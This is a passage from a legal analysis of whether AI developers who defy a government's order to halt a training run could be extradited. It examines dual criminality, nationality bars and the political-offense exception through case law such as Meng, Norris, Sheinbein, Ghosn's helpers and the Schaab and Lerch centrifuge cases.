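In the third version, the developers are in London and direct computers in Iceland. Because they act in London, the court again constructs the mirror image. Under *El-Khouri*, anything that happened in a third country stays there, so the judge imagines two people in California using machines in Iceland in defiance of a British order. A British statute that covered training on machines in Britain would not reach them. If the real machines were in Virginia, the mirror image would place them in Britain, and the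 same statute probably would apply. Renting American servers would also help the prosecution by strengthening the link to the United States that American law requires.

### Whether the order moves with the acts

All of this assumes that a British judge would treat the American order as if a British minister had given it. If the judge transposed only the physical acts to Britain, there would be no British order to defy, and the two people would only have been doing calculations on rented computers, which is legal.

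When courts imagine the acts taking place in the requested state, they have usually moved some of the legal background there too. In *Re Collins* (1905), a man wanted for perjury in California argued that the officer who took his oath had no authority in Canada. Justice Duff, in British Columbia, held that a judge should also move the accused's "environment", including the local institutions and laws that gave his acts their legal character. The exception is the law that defines the crime, which must come from the requested state. The House of Lords followed this reasoning in *Norris* when it imagined a British investigation in place of the American one.

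On this approach, a court in B, where the developer is found, treats A's halt order as if it had been issued in B, but uses B's own law to decide whether disobeying it is a crime. If B punishes people who defy halt orders from its own AI regulator, the judge can treat A's order as equivalent to one of those, even if B's regulator never sent this company an order. If B has no such statute, treating the order as B's own does not help A, because disobeying it would still break no law in B.

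One European case also involved defiance of an official order. A Czech court convicted Jozef Grundza, a Slovak, of obstructing an official decision because he drove in Prague after a Czech authority had banned him from driving. When the Czech authorities wanted Slovakia to enforce his sentence, a Slovak court doubted that ignoring a Czech authority could be a crime in Slovakia. The EU Court of Justice rejected that approach in 2017. According to the European Judicial Network, it said a judge must ask whether the act, if committed at home, would have infringed a similar interest protected by national law. The ruling concerned the transfer of sentences between EU members and does not bind a court considering an American request, but its reasoning would apply equally well to a halt order.

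The question becomes harder when the requesting state's law supplies part of a different crime, such as fraud. This was the central issue in *United States v. Meng* (2020), a ruling by Associate Chief Justice Heather Holmes of the Supreme Court of British Columbia. Canadian police had arrested Meng Wanzhou, the chief financial officer of the Chinese telecommunications company Huawei, at Vancouver airport in 2018. The United States alleged that in 2013 she had misled the bank HSBC by telling one of its executives that Skycom, a company that did business in Iran, was an ordinary business partner of Huawei, when Huawei actually controlled it. HSBC had already promised American prosecutors that it would not violate sanctions again, so keeping Huawei as a client could have exposed the bank to heavy penalties.

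In Canada, fraud requires a lie that causes someone a loss or a real risk of loss. Canada had dropped most of its own sanctions on Iran by the time its government let the case proceed. Meng therefore argued that the same lie to a Canadian bank would have put nobody at risk. Canada's attorney general, who presented the American case, replied that the lie was fraud even without the sanctions, because it kept the bank from making an informed decision. He also argued that the court could consider the sanctions as background (Lim 2020, *Canadian Judge Dismisses Meng Wanzhou's Application to End Extradition Hearings*).

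Holmes rejected the first argument, because the only risk in the American file came from the sanctions. She accepted the second. In her view, the essence of the conduct was lying to a bank in a way that put it at risk, and American law merely explained why there was a risk. A Canadian prosecutor could already charge someone in Canada whose lies had exposed an American bank to American penalties, and she saw no reason for an extradition judge to take a narrower view. She relied on an Ontario case in which the courts considered Germany's definition of taxable income to decide whether hiding money was tax evasion.

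Meng's lawyers warned that this would let foreign governments enforce offensive laws through Canadian courts. They could point to John Anderson, who had escaped slavery in Missouri. In 1860 a Canadian court was prepared to return him on a murder charge that depended partly on slave law. National Magazine's *Extradition ruling almost certain to be challenged* recounts that he later went free. Holmes replied that economic sanctions do not offend Canadian values as slavery does, and that the justice minister must refuse any surrender that would be unjust or oppressive.

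Silver finds this general view of the conduct consistent with other parts of Canadian criminal law. But she objects that Holmes treated dual criminality as a separate statutory requirement to check off and never explicitly weighed Meng's individual rights. No appeal court settled the matter, because Meng made a deal with American prosecutors and went home in 2021, before Holmes had decided whether the evidence was sufficient.

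The ruling would help the United States only if the executive or the engineer had deceived someone. Openly defying an order involves no deception, so Canadian fraud law would not apply.

### Charging a different crime

If B has no law against defying halt orders, A's prosecutors will look for an ordinary crime in the same events. The most obvious candidate is probably fraud against the company that rents out the computers. Suppose the executive knows the provider would turn away a customer under a halt order, so he says he needs the machines for weather forecasts. If serving him exposes the provider to American penalties, the reasoning in *Meng* supports a fraud charge. The provider's potential loss is harder to identify if it is a foreign company that faces no penalty and gets paid on time.

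A British court would also consider where he told the lie. If he told it in California, subsection (3) would apply, and the judge would treat it as if he had told it in Britain. If he told it in London, the mirror test would apply, and the United States would face the limits on fraud it conceded in *El-Khouri*. A separate 1993 act lets English courts try some cross-border frauds when the victim's loss occurs in England, so a lie from London that cost an American provider money might still meet the test.

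English law generally does not treat information as property that can be stolen. In *Oxford v Moss* (1979), a student took an exam paper, intending to read it and put it back, and the court held that he had not stolen the confidential information in it. By the same reasoning, an engineer who copied the model's weights onto her own drive would not have stolen them, although she would commit theft if she took the company's drive to keep.

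A hacking charge would be stronger. The Computer Misuse Act 1990 covers people abroad who break into computers in Britain. If the engineer logged into her former employer's California servers from London without permission and copied the weights, the equivalent case would be someone in California breaking into British servers. Britain would punish that with a sentence of up to two years for the basic offense. The charge would fail if the company itself had decided to defy the order and had given her access, because it depends on her lacking permission.

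Prosecutors could also charge the executive with smuggling if he took the weights out of the United States without a license. A British judge would have to decide whether the American list of controlled technology was part of the environment or part of the definition of the crime. If it was part of the definition, the charge would fail unless Britain also restricted the export of such weights.

Lies to the authorities may be the most useful evidence for A. If the two told American inspectors that the run had stopped, or deleted records that investigators had demanded, a British judge could follow *Norris* and treat this as if they had obstructed a similar British investigation. Developers who defied the order openly and answered every question truthfully would be harder to extradite on this basis.

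### Sanctions and export cases

Like halt orders, export controls and sanctions depend on foreign policy, so a serious crime in one country may be ordinary business in another. The United States has often requested extradition under these laws, with mixed results.

In 2009 French police arrested Majid Kakavand, an Iranian engineer who had allegedly used a front company in Malaysia to buy American electronics for Iran's military. *Middleman Arrested for Allegedly Directing Malaysia-Based Iranian Illicit Procurement Scheme* (Albright, Brannan and Stricker, 2010) reports that he faced fifteen American counts, including smuggling, money laundering, false statements and fraud. French judges refused to extradite him in May 2010 because they concluded that his dealings had not violated French law, according to AP's *French court rules against extradition of Iranian engineer*. French agencies had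 already found that the goods were not "dual-use" (civilian products with military applications), a finding that Export Law Blog's *France Refuses U.S. Extradition Request in Export Case* (2010) says foreshadowed the ruling.

Politics may also have influenced the ruling. Within two weeks, Iran released a French academic it had held on espionage charges, and a French court paroled an Iranian serving a life sentence for murder. The Institute for Science and International Security inferred in *Was Kakavand's Acquittal Part of a Quid Pro Quo with Iran?* (2010) that France had made an exchange. That is plausible, but the agencies' findings gave the judges a separate legal reason for their ruling.

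In 2023, Spanish police arrested Alejandro Cao de Benós, who calls himself a special delegate of North Korea, in Madrid. AFP's *Spaniard accused of helping N.Korea evade US sanctions arrested* (2023) reports that the United States accused him of conspiring with cryptocurrency experts to help North Korea evade American sanctions. Catalan News' *Catalan on FBI most wanted list over North Korea links arrested* (2023) reports that Spain's National Court released him on bail. The court later refused extradition, reportedly because the alleged conduct was not a crime in Spain and because he is a Spanish citizen.

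Italy's justice minister, Carlo Nordio, ended one extradition case before a court had ruled on it. Italian police arrested Mohammad Abedini, an Iranian engineer, in Milan in December 2024. The United States accused him of supplying technology for a drone that killed three American soldiers in Jordan. Three days after his arrest, Iran arrested an Italian journalist, Cecilia Sala. Iran released her on January 8, 2025, and Nordio had Abedini freed four days later. Nordio said that Italian law had no equivalent to the charge of violating the American emergency-powers act, and that nothing supported the separate charge of aiding terrorists. The first reason is a standard dual-criminality argument, but the timing makes it hard to believe that the law alone decided the case.

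The United States has had much more success with extradition in recent cases about exports to Russia. Cyprus surrendered Arthur Petrov, a Russian-German national, in 2024. He allegedly told American suppliers that their components were for fire-security systems when the real customer supplied Russian weapons manufacturers, according to the US Department of Justice's *Russian-German National Extradited for Illegally Exporting to Russia Sensitive U.S.-Sourced Microelectronics*. Prosecutors added smuggling, wire fraud and money laundering to the export charges. Estonia surrendered its own citizen Andrey Shevlyakov in August 2025. He too had allegedly misled suppliers and used shell companies, according to the Justice Department's *Estonian National Extradited to the United States to Face Charges* (2025).

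France, which had refused to extradite Kakavand, surrendered Yana Leonova in 2025 over exports of aviation equipment to Russia. The allegations include false destinations and front companies. Duane Morris' *Extradition To The US To Face Russian Export Charges* (2025) notes that it is unclear whether she contested the request.

Kakavand's case is strong evidence that this pattern does not depend on whether the charges include ordinary crimes such as fraud, since he faced nearly all the same ordinary charges as Petrov. The French judges refused extradition because they found the trade behind the alleged lies lawful. A Canadian judge following *Meng* might have asked instead whether the lies had put the American suppliers at risk, and could have approved extradition on the same file.

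A better explanation is that the requested state had a similar law of its own. The EU has restricted exports of military technology to Russia since 2014 and greatly extended the restrictions in 2022, so Cyprus, Estonia and France could recognize the conduct as illegal. A Dutch case about exports to Iran also supports this explanation. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, the courts rejected the defense's arguments because the unlicensed exports would have been a crime if made from the Netherlands. The French case also involved exports to Iran, but the goods in the Dutch case were controlled.

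Bulgaria fits less neatly. The law firm Duane Morris reports that it extradited two Russians, Sergey Ivin and Oleg Olshansky, over sanctioned metal products sold between 2017 and 2021, before the EU broadly restricted trade in Russian metals. The charges include money laundering, which may be why Bulgaria could extradite them. The law's effect is also hard to separate from that of politics, because European governments passed their own restrictions on Russia out of agreement with American policy, and that agreement would have made them more willing to cooperate anyway. A pending case in Georgia may be a better test, because Georgia has not adopted the EU's sanctions. Police in Tbilisi arrested a Russian woman whom the United States wants over aircraft parts.

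These cases suggest that A should expect any state that has not itself restricted training to refuse extradition for defying a halt order. Adding a fraud charge might help in some courts, but A could not rely on it.

### Making it a crime in both countries

States can reduce the problem in advance by waiving the dual-criminality check or by agreeing to punish the same conduct. The EU has done both. Under the European arrest warrant, which has replaced extradition between its members, judges do not check dual criminality for 32 listed types of offense if the maximum sentence in the state issuing the warrant is at least three years. The list includes fraud, sabotage and "computer-related crime", but does not mention AI or defiance of a regulator. If two developers fled from France to Spain, a French prosecutor might classify their offense as computer-related crime, though this would be a stretch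 because the category is mainly for offenses like hacking.

For crimes outside the list, a judge may still refuse. In 2018, Spain asked Germany to surrender the Catalan leader Carles Puigdemont. A German court rejected the charge of rebellion because the closest German crime required more violence, but it was willing to surrender him for misuse of public funds. Spain could then have tried him only for that, and it withdrew the warrant. A government that wanted to try an executive for defying a halt order might likewise drop its request if it could try the executive only for a minor computer offense.

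The EU's Directive 2024/1226 shows how states can create a shared crime. All EU members had to apply the same sanctions, but they punished violations differently, and two allowed only administrative penalties. The directive required every member except Denmark, which has an opt-out from EU criminal law, to make serious, intentional violations a crime by May 2025, with a maximum sentence of at least five years for the gravest. These members must also be able to prosecute their own citizens for violations abroad. The directive covers only the EU's own sanctions, so helping someone evade a purely American measure could still be legal in Europe.

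A similar agreement on halt orders would have to define the offense, require a sentence long enough for extradition, and cover what at least the parties' own citizens do abroad. Britain's mirror test makes the last requirement important. If the British offense applied only to training runs in Britain, an American request over a run in London could still fail, even though both countries had banned the same conduct.

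The closest existing proposal is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against building superintelligent AI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, a tenth of the threshold in the Sanders bill. The paper acknowledges that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

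The draft also restricts research that could lead to superintelligence or make the ban harder to verify. *Article IX*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, would require each country to penalize researchers and organizations that break these restrictions, and to pass any laws needed to do so. This would do much to establish dual criminality for research, but the penalties might not be severe enough for extradition. They must be proportionate and strong enough to deter, yet the article sets no minimum prison term, so a country could comply by imposing large fines, which would not support extradition. In addition, the duty applies to "domestic" researchers, so the mirror test would not be met if a country's law stopped at its border.

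A note to the draft suggests that countries might treat the deliberate pursuit of superintelligence, at the expense of the people of Earth, as a crime against humanity. In Britain, section 137 has a separate rule for genocide, war crimes and crimes against humanity, which does not use the mirror test. If Britain added the new crime to its law, it could extradite developers to the United States for a run they carried out in Iceland before coming to London. The rule would not cover a run they directed from London, because it applies only when none of the conduct took place in the United Kingdom.

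## Countries that do not surrender their own citizens

Even if B also punishes people who defy halt orders, which satisfies dual criminality, it may refuse to surrender the executive and the engineer because they are its citizens. Lawyers call this rule the nationality bar. Costa, a legal scholar at Portugal's Constitutional Court, associates it mainly with civil-law states, whose law rests on written codes. Common-law states such as Britain do not object in principle to extraditing their own citizens.

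### Where the bar comes from

Swissinfo's *Why Switzerland does not extradite its own citizens* attributes the Swiss rule to a distrust of politically motivated justice that arose in the nineteenth century, when many Europeans fled biased courts after the liberal revolutions and found refuge in Switzerland. Under a treaty from that period between Switzerland and the United Kingdom, held in the collections of the National Library of New Zealand, neither government would hand over its own citizens to the other.

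The Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of the Second Senate of 18 July 2005* (2005) explains Germany's bar on extraditing its own citizens. The judges said the bar protects citizens from the uncertainty of a trial in a legal system they do not know, under laws they had no democratic say in making. They denied that it exists to spare anyone a just sentence. They also recalled how the Nazi government had stripped Jewish Germans of the protection of citizenship.

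These reasons fit the engineer better than the executive. The executive is a citizen of A and could vote on its laws, while the engineer worked there as a foreigner. But most nationality bars apply to all citizens alike, and judges do not ask whether the reasons fit the person in court.

Common-law countries came to extradite their own citizens largely because they rarely punished crimes committed abroad. In 1877 English judges had to free Alfred Wilson, a British subject accused of theft in Switzerland, because the treaty between the two countries barred his extradition. No English court could try him for the theft, so he escaped trial. The American government also holds, as Arnold & Porter explain, that a state should be able to prosecute anyone who breaks its laws, whatever their nationality. It therefore surrenders Americans and tries to limit nationality exceptions when it negotiates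 treaties.

### Which states will surrender a citizen

Russia, China and the United Arab Emirates have some of the strictest rules. Article 61 of the Russian constitution, as translated in Bucknell University's *The Constitution of the Russian Federation*, prohibits extraditing any citizen. China's extradition law, which appears in UNODC's *Conditions for Extradition*, requires the government to reject a request for anyone who is a Chinese national under Chinese law. Article 38 of the Emirati constitution also prohibits extraditing citizens, but it does not cover the many foreign engineers who live in Dubai on long-term visas.

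France and Germany are just as strict toward countries outside the EU. According to FRA's *Basic Law for the Federal Republic of Germany*, "No German may be extradited to a foreign country", except to other EU members and international courts. French law lets the government surrender only people who are not French. So if A is the United States, a minister in Paris or Berlin could not hand over a French or German engineer even if he wanted to. Brazil never surrenders citizens by birth, but it can surrender naturalized citizens for drug trafficking or for ordinary crimes they committed before naturalization, according to the University of Nottingham's *Extradition*, a collection of national laws.

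Under Article 7 of Switzerland's *Federal Act on International Mutual Assistance in Criminal Matters* (1981), Swiss citizens can be extradited only if they consent in writing, and they can withdraw that consent until the authorities order their surrender. A developer might consent if American prosecutors offered her a good plea bargain. The same act could also protect foreigners, because unless a treaty provides otherwise, Switzerland must reject requests over offenses against "regulations on currency, trade or economic measures". A halt order that took the form of an export control, like the Commerce Department's letter of June 2026, would probably fall within that exclusion.

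Japan's *Act of Extradition* (1953, Japanese Law Translation) bars the surrender of Japanese nationals unless a treaty provides otherwise, and Japan's treaty with the United States lets each country surrender its own nationals at its discretion. The justice minister can reject a request at the outset if surrender seems inappropriate. Courts may also refuse for ordinary reasons, such as insufficient evidence. American prosecutors accused Takashi Okamoto, a Japanese scientist, of taking research materials from the Cleveland Clinic to benefit a Japanese institute. In 2004 the Tokyo High Court refused to extradite him because it found too little evidence that he had meant to benefit the institute. Estonia's constitution also allows treaties to override its bar on surrendering citizens, so Estonia could lawfully send Andrey Shevlyakov to the United States in 2025.

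Israel used to strictly bar the extradition of its citizens but dropped most of that bar after one case. Samuel Sheinbein, a Maryland teenager, fled to Israel in 1997 after a killing in his home state and claimed citizenship through his father. The Israeli Supreme Court refused to extradite him because he was a citizen, despite doubts about his connection to the country, according to a translated judgment published by the law firm Afik & Co. The Library of Congress (2014) describes amendments in 1999 and 2001 that opened the way to surrendering Israelis. Israel can now send someone who was both a citizen and a resident at the time of the offense abroad for trial, if the other state promises to let him serve any sentence in Israel. In 2006 it used this power to send Ze'ev Rosenstein to the United States over an ecstasy-smuggling conspiracy he had run from Israel.

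Britain, Canada and the United States have no general bar on extraditing their own citizens. Ian Norris's British nationality was no defense when the United States sought his extradition for obstruction of justice. Canada's constitution gives citizens a right to remain in the country, but the Supreme Court held in *United States v. Cotroni* (1989) that extradition is a reasonable limit on that right. Frank Cotroni had allegedly arranged heroin sales to the United States by telephone from Canada, and Canada could have tried him itself. A Canadian engineer who directed a training run from Toronto could therefore not rely on her citizenship, or on never having left Canada, to block extradition.

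The American rule took longer to settle. Under a treaty with France, neither country was "bound" to deliver up its own citizens. In *Valentine v. United States ex rel. Neidecker* (1936), the Supreme Court read this as giving the president no power to surrender American citizens. Congress later passed a statute that allows the Secretary of State to do so if the treaty's other requirements are met.

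### Surrender within the EU

EU members that long refused to surrender their citizens to anyone now surrender them to each other under the European arrest warrant. Germany had to amend its constitution first, in 2000. Spain later sought Mamoun Darkazanli, a German-Syrian citizen, for allegedly supporting al-Qaeda. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court suspended his surrender on the day it was due and, the following year, struck down the country's first law implementing the warrant.

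The judges accepted in principle that Germans could be surrendered, but objected that the law ignored where the person had acted. If essential parts of the act and its result occur in Germany, a German can normally expect a German investigation rather than surrender. If they occur in another member state, he must expect to answer for his conduct there. If he acts in Germany and the result occurs abroad, a judge must weigh the seriousness of the offense and the chances of prosecuting it effectively against his rights.

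A German engineer who defied a French halt order by training a model in Berlin, on German machines, would have a good argument under this test, because both the work and the finished model would be in Germany. French prosecutors would reply that the danger crosses borders. The judges singled out terrorism and organized trafficking as inherently cross-border crimes, but adding an unauthorized training run to that group would be a stretch.

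A different rule applies when a country outside the EU seeks an EU citizen who is in a member state other than his own. Aleksei Petruhhin, an Estonian, was in Latvia when Russia requested his extradition on drug charges. Latvian law protected Latvians from extradition, and he claimed the same protection. In 2016 the EU Court of Justice ruled that Latvia did not have to give it to him but did have to inform Estonia of the request. If Estonia had jurisdiction to prosecute him for acts abroad and issued an arrest warrant, Latvia had to surrender him to Estonia instead of Russia. Before extraditing him to Russia, Latvia also had to check that he would not face inhuman treatment there.

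A country's refusal to surrender its own citizens may do little to protect them when they travel. Romano Pisciotti, an Italian businessman, was changing planes in Frankfurt in 2013 when German police arrested him at the request of the United States, which accused him of price-fixing in the market for marine hoses. Germany surrendered him, though it would not have surrendered a German citizen. He served his sentence and then sued Germany for damages. The Court of Justice ruled in 2018 that Germany could treat him differently from its own citizens as long as Italy had had the chance to ask for him. Italy had known about the case but had not issued a warrant.

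An Italian engineer arrested in Germany for defying an American halt order would likewise depend on Italy to request her surrender. Italy could do so only if its prosecutors had their own charge against her. Today they probably would not, so dual criminality would remain her better defense.

### Trying the developer at home

States that refuse to surrender their citizens usually say they can try them at home instead. Many treaties require these states to "extradite or prosecute". Under the 1957 European Convention on Extradition, a state that refuses to surrender a citizen must submit the case to its own prosecutors if the requesting state asks. The prosecutors may still decide not to bring charges.

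B could try the engineer instead of extraditing her only if it had a suitable offense, jurisdiction, enough evidence and the will to prosecute. The offense would be the hardest to find, even if B had a halt statute. A judge in an extradition hearing may treat A's order as if B's own regulator had issued it, but a trial court has to apply the law to what actually happened, and B's regulator never ordered the engineer to stop. B could therefore find that her conduct meets the dual criminality test, refuse to surrender her because she is its citizen, and have no charge to bring against her.

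B could close this gap by making it a crime to defy certain foreign orders, or by giving her an order of its own. The second solution would be faster, but B could punish her only for what she did after receiving the new order. Darkazanli benefited from a similar gap, and Germany never tried him. Germany did not make it a crime to support a foreign terrorist organization until August 2002, and its prosecutors had no evidence that he had supported one after 2001.

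Jurisdiction should be less of a problem. B can punish the two for what they do on its territory. Many civil-law states can also punish their citizens for crimes committed abroad, so that the bar on extraditing them does not let them go unpunished. B would need this wider jurisdiction to charge the pair with anything they did in A before they left.

Much of the evidence would be in A, including the order, the company's messages and the testimony of former colleagues. A might hesitate to send it, because its officials might have to show why the run was dangerous by giving technical details of the model to prosecutors in B, which would like to build one itself. Without the evidence from A, B's prosecutors might be unable to prove that the engineer knew about the order.

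A lack of political will can defeat a prosecution even when the crime is obvious. Britain wanted Andrei Lugovoi for the murder of Alexander Litvinenko, a former Russian intelligence officer who died of polonium poisoning in London in 2006. Russia refused to extradite him, citing its constitution, and offered to consider a trial at home if Britain sent the evidence, but Britain insisted on a trial in London. Lugovoi won a seat in the Russian parliament the next year. Israel, by contrast, fulfilled its duty to prosecute Sheinbein. Murder was a crime in Israel, Israeli courts could try citizens for killings abroad, and members of the US Congress had threatened to cut off aid. Sheinbein pleaded guilty in 1999 and received 24 years in prison.

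A prosecution for defying a halt order would lack much of what made the Sheinbein case possible. There would be no body and perhaps no injured person, and B's government might regard the engineer as an asset. The government could open an investigation to satisfy the treaty and prolong it until the training was finished.

### Carlos Ghosn and the men who helped him escape

Carlos Ghosn, the former chairman of Nissan, was on bail in Japan on charges of financial misconduct when he fled to Lebanon in December 2019. He is a citizen of Lebanon, France and Brazil. Lebanon does not extradite its citizens and had no extradition treaty with Japan. Lebanese prosecutors questioned him, banned him from traveling and asked Japan for the case file, but Lebanon is not known to have tried him on the Japanese charges.

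In March 2021 the United States extradited two of its own citizens, Michael Taylor and his son Peter, for helping Carlos Ghosn escape from Japan. American police had arrested them in Massachusetts in May 2020 at Japan's request. The Taylors argued that Japan did not punish jumping bail at the time and so could not punish them for assisting it. American judges found that the charge of helping a suspect escape met the treaty's requirements. In Japan, Michael received two years in prison and Peter twenty months.

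The helpers went to prison and the man they had rescued stayed free, mainly because their countries had different rules about extraditing citizens. The outcome could be similar after a halt order. If the executive is safe in B, A's prosecutors could still pursue a British friend who shipped him the hard drives or a Canadian who arranged the rented machines. Prosecuting helpers might slow the project, because few people could count on the protection that the executive has. It would not help if B already had the staff and hardware he needed.

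### Two passports or one

If B is Russia, both the executive and the engineer are safe from extradition as long as they stay there. The executive's passport from A makes no difference, because under Article 62 of the Russian constitution a second citizenship does not reduce a citizen's rights unless a federal law or treaty provides otherwise. Switzerland also refuses to extradite dual nationals who are on its territory unless they consent. If B is Britain or Canada, neither can use citizenship as a defense.

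In some countries the executive would be worse off than the engineer, because he may no longer be a citizen of B. The National Immigration Administration's *Nationality Law of the People's Republic of China* (1980) does not recognize dual nationality, and a Chinese citizen who settles abroad and takes another nationality automatically loses the Chinese one. Japanese citizens who choose to naturalize elsewhere also lose their Japanese nationality. If the executive was born in B and later became a citizen of A, he might still have a B passport that looks valid but no right to the protection B gives its citizens. The engineer would keep that protection because she never naturalized in A.

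Brazil extradited Claudia Hoerig to the United States in 2018 after declaring that she had lost her Brazilian nationality by becoming American. Born in Brazil, she had become an American citizen before she allegedly shot her husband in Ohio in 2007 and flew home. *Análise do caso de extradição da brasileira nata Cláudia Cristina Sobral* (2021) notes that justices on Brazil's Supreme Court disagreed about whether naturalization abroad was enough or whether she had to renounce her nationality unambiguously. Brazil amended its constitution in 2023 so that citizens no longer lose their nationality merely by acquiring another, so a Brazilian executive who naturalized in A today would be much safer from extradition.

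In Israel, the terms of surrender would depend on where the two lived when they committed the offense. If they started the run the day after arriving from A, a court might find that they were citizens but not yet residents. Israel could then surrender them without any promise that they would return to serve their sentences.

The protection also ends at B's border. Pisciotti was arrested while passing through Frankfurt, and an executive who is safe in São Paulo could be arrested during a stopover in London. This seriously restricts people who raise money, recruit and buy hardware internationally, but it may hardly affect an engineer who can work remotely.

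### Citizenship acquired after the offense

Someone whose citizenship does not protect them from extradition might try to obtain one that does. France prevents this by judging nationality at the time of the offense. Mario Sandoval, a former Argentine police officer who had become French, challenged the rule when Argentina sought his extradition over a 1976 disappearance. The Constitutional Council's *Decision no. 2014-427 QPC of 14 November 2014* (2014) upheld the rule, partly because legislators had wanted to stop people from using naturalization to escape extradition. France extradited Sandoval in 2019.

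Israel now uses the date of the offense as well, under section 1A of UNODC's *Extradition Law 5714-1954* (1954). The 1999 amendment had used the date of the extradition request, so a fugitive could have gained protection by settling in Israel before the request. The European Convention generally uses the date of the extradition decision, which gives a fugitive even longer. A state can set a stricter rule, as France has.

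Russia's bar on extradition depends only on whether the person is a citizen, and Article 6 of its constitution makes citizenship equal however a person acquired it. Edward Snowden, the American intelligence contractor who leaked secret surveillance files in 2013, became a Russian citizen in 2022. This changed little in practice, because Russia had already refused to return him, but it would make a later change of policy harder. The United Arab Emirates has allowed officials to nominate scientists and other specialists for citizenship since 2021, and these new citizens may keep their existing nationality. A government that wanted to recruit a particular AI developer could therefore offer her citizenship as well as computers.

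A long training run complicates the French rule, because the offense may continue for months. Suppose a foreign engineer defies the order in March, becomes French in June and finishes the run in September. France could surrender her for the part of the offense she committed before becoming French, if the other conditions were met, but French law would protect her for the part she committed afterward. A's prosecutors would do best to limit their request to the earlier part, and under the rule of speciality they could not add charges for the later months without France's consent.

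## The political-offense exception

A developer whose citizenship does not prevent extradition may argue instead that defying a halt order is a political crime. Under the political-offense exception, states do not extradite people for political crimes. Belgium wrote this rule into law in 1833, and most extradition treaties now include it. It protects people who rebel against bad governments and, as Arnold & Porter note, keeps the requested state out of another country's domestic politics.

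### Pure and relative political offenses

A pure political offense is a crime against the state alone. The standard examples are treason, espionage and sedition (stirring up rebellion). Judges normally refuse extradition for these crimes regardless of motive. The exception also arises in cases of coup plotting. Neff and Zagaris (2026) report that the exception in the US-Brazil extradition treaty complicates the possible extradition of Alexandre Ramagem, a former Brazilian intelligence chief convicted over a coup attempt.

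A relative political offense is an ordinary crime, such as murder or arson, committed for a political purpose. The judge has to decide whether the crime is political enough to prevent extradition.

Defying a halt order is not a political offense merely because it needs no victim and is a crime only because a government gave an instruction. Fishing without a license shares both features with pure political offenses, and no one considers it political. Treason and espionage are different because they attack the state's security or its form of government. A's prosecutors could therefore make extradition harder by describing a training run as treason or espionage, as German prosecutors found in two cases about nuclear technology.

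### Two centrifuge engineers

Karl-Heinz Schaab had worked for the German company MAN on gas centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, and he supplied Iraq with classified documents about an advanced design. According to Case Studies of Illicit Procurement Networks' *Iraq's Acquisition of Gas Centrifuge Technology*, he fled to Brazil in July 1996 after learning that he would probably face a treason charge. Brazilian police arrested him that December. Brazil's constitution forbids extraditing foreigners for political crimes, and in March 1998 the country's Supreme Court refused to extradite him. It held that passing state secrets to a foreign power is a purely political crime, because such crimes include offenses against a state's external security as well as its internal order.

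Schaab had acted for money, but this did not help Germany's request. He was unhappy in Brazil and later returned to Germany voluntarily. In 1999 a German court sentenced him to five years for treason. It counted each of his 15 months in a Brazilian jail as three because conditions there had been harsh, and he served no more time.

The Swiss Federal Supreme Court reached a different result in *1A.108/2005* (2005). German prosecutors accused a German engineer living in Switzerland of taking 4 to 5 million francs to help Libya obtain centrifuges. (The judgment omits his name, but the facts match Gotthard Lerch's case.) The prosecutors sought his extradition for breaking Germany's weapons-control law and for aiding attempted treason. They argued that the treason charge was not political because he had sold his expertise for profit, accepting the risk of a nuclear catastrophe, and had not acted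 on any political views.

The judges rejected that argument. Swiss courts classify treason as an "absolute" political offense, their term for a pure one, so Lerch's motive was irrelevant. But the judges allowed extradition on the weapons charges, on condition that Germany not use the same facts to punish him for treason. He later admitted to illegal exports in a plea bargain and received five and a half years in prison, according to Arms Control Today's *Germany Convicts Khan Associate*.

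Both men had allegedly sold nuclear know-how for money. Germany obtained Lerch's extradition because it had also charged him with a weapons offense, which the Swiss judges could separate from the treason charge. Likewise, A should charge its developers with breaking a licensing or safety law. If it classified the model's weights as state secrets and charged a developer with betraying them, it might never get her back.

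Even a well-chosen charge might fail in Brazil. In 2019 its Supreme Court refused to extradite Ali Sipahi, a naturalized Brazilian, to Turkey. Informe Manaus' *STF nega extradição de empresário turco naturalizado brasileiro Ali Sipahi* reports that one reason was that the alleged acts might fall under Brazil's National Security Law, whose offenses the court treated as political crimes. Brazil has since repealed that law, but a judge could apply the same reasoning to the crimes that replaced it.

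To claim jurisdiction over the engineer's work in B, A may have to invoke the protective principle and argue that her training run threatens its national security. The more convincing that argument is, the more her offense resembles the ones that Brazil and Switzerland refuse to extradite for. Article 3 of the Swiss Confederation's *Mutual Assistance Act* (1981) requires refusal if an act appears to be directed against the requesting state's "national security or military defence". The German text is narrower and refers to national defense and military strength, so it probably wouldn't cover an ordinary commercial run, though it might cover a run for a foreign army.

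### Ordinary crimes with a political purpose

For relative political offenses, English and American judges use the incidence test, which comes from *In re Castioni* (1890). During an armed uprising in the Swiss canton of Ticino, Angelo Castioni shot a member of the cantonal government and fled to England. The English judges refused to return him because he had fired during the uprising and to further it. Under the resulting rule, as described in a Canadian ruling in the Federal Courts Reports, the crime must be part of a violent political disturbance, such as a war, revolution or rebellion.

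Judges soon narrowed the test. In 1894 an English court approved the extradition of a French anarchist who had bombed a Paris café. *International Terrorism and Political Offense Exception Extradition* explains that violence against private citizens no longer qualified as a political offense after this ruling.

The leading American case is *Quinn v. Robinson* (1986), decided by the U.S. Court of Appeals. Britain wanted to try William Quinn, a former member of the Irish Republican Army (IRA), for the 1975 murder of a London police constable. The judges approved his extradition two to one. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Court OKs Extradition of IRA Member* quotes their reason, which was that there had been an uprising in Northern Ireland but "there was no uprising in England".

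Swiss judges use the predominance test, under which a crime counts as political if its political side outweighs its criminal side. In *Urteil vom 20. Oktober 1933 i. S. Ockert* (1933), the Swiss Federal Supreme Court refused to extradite a man to Germany over a killing in the violent struggle for power there. Under the modern version of the test, the crime must be part of a struggle for power in the state and closely connected to what that struggle is about, and the harm must be proportionate to the political aim. An armed uprising is not required, and resistance to a dictatorship can qualify.

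Austria's exception is more generous. Under *§ 14 ARHG Strafbare Handlungen politischen Charakters* (JUSLINE), a person who acted with political motives or aims cannot be extradited unless the criminal character of the act outweighs its political character. The judge considers all the circumstances, especially the method, the means and the seriousness of the consequences. The statute does not mention a struggle for power.

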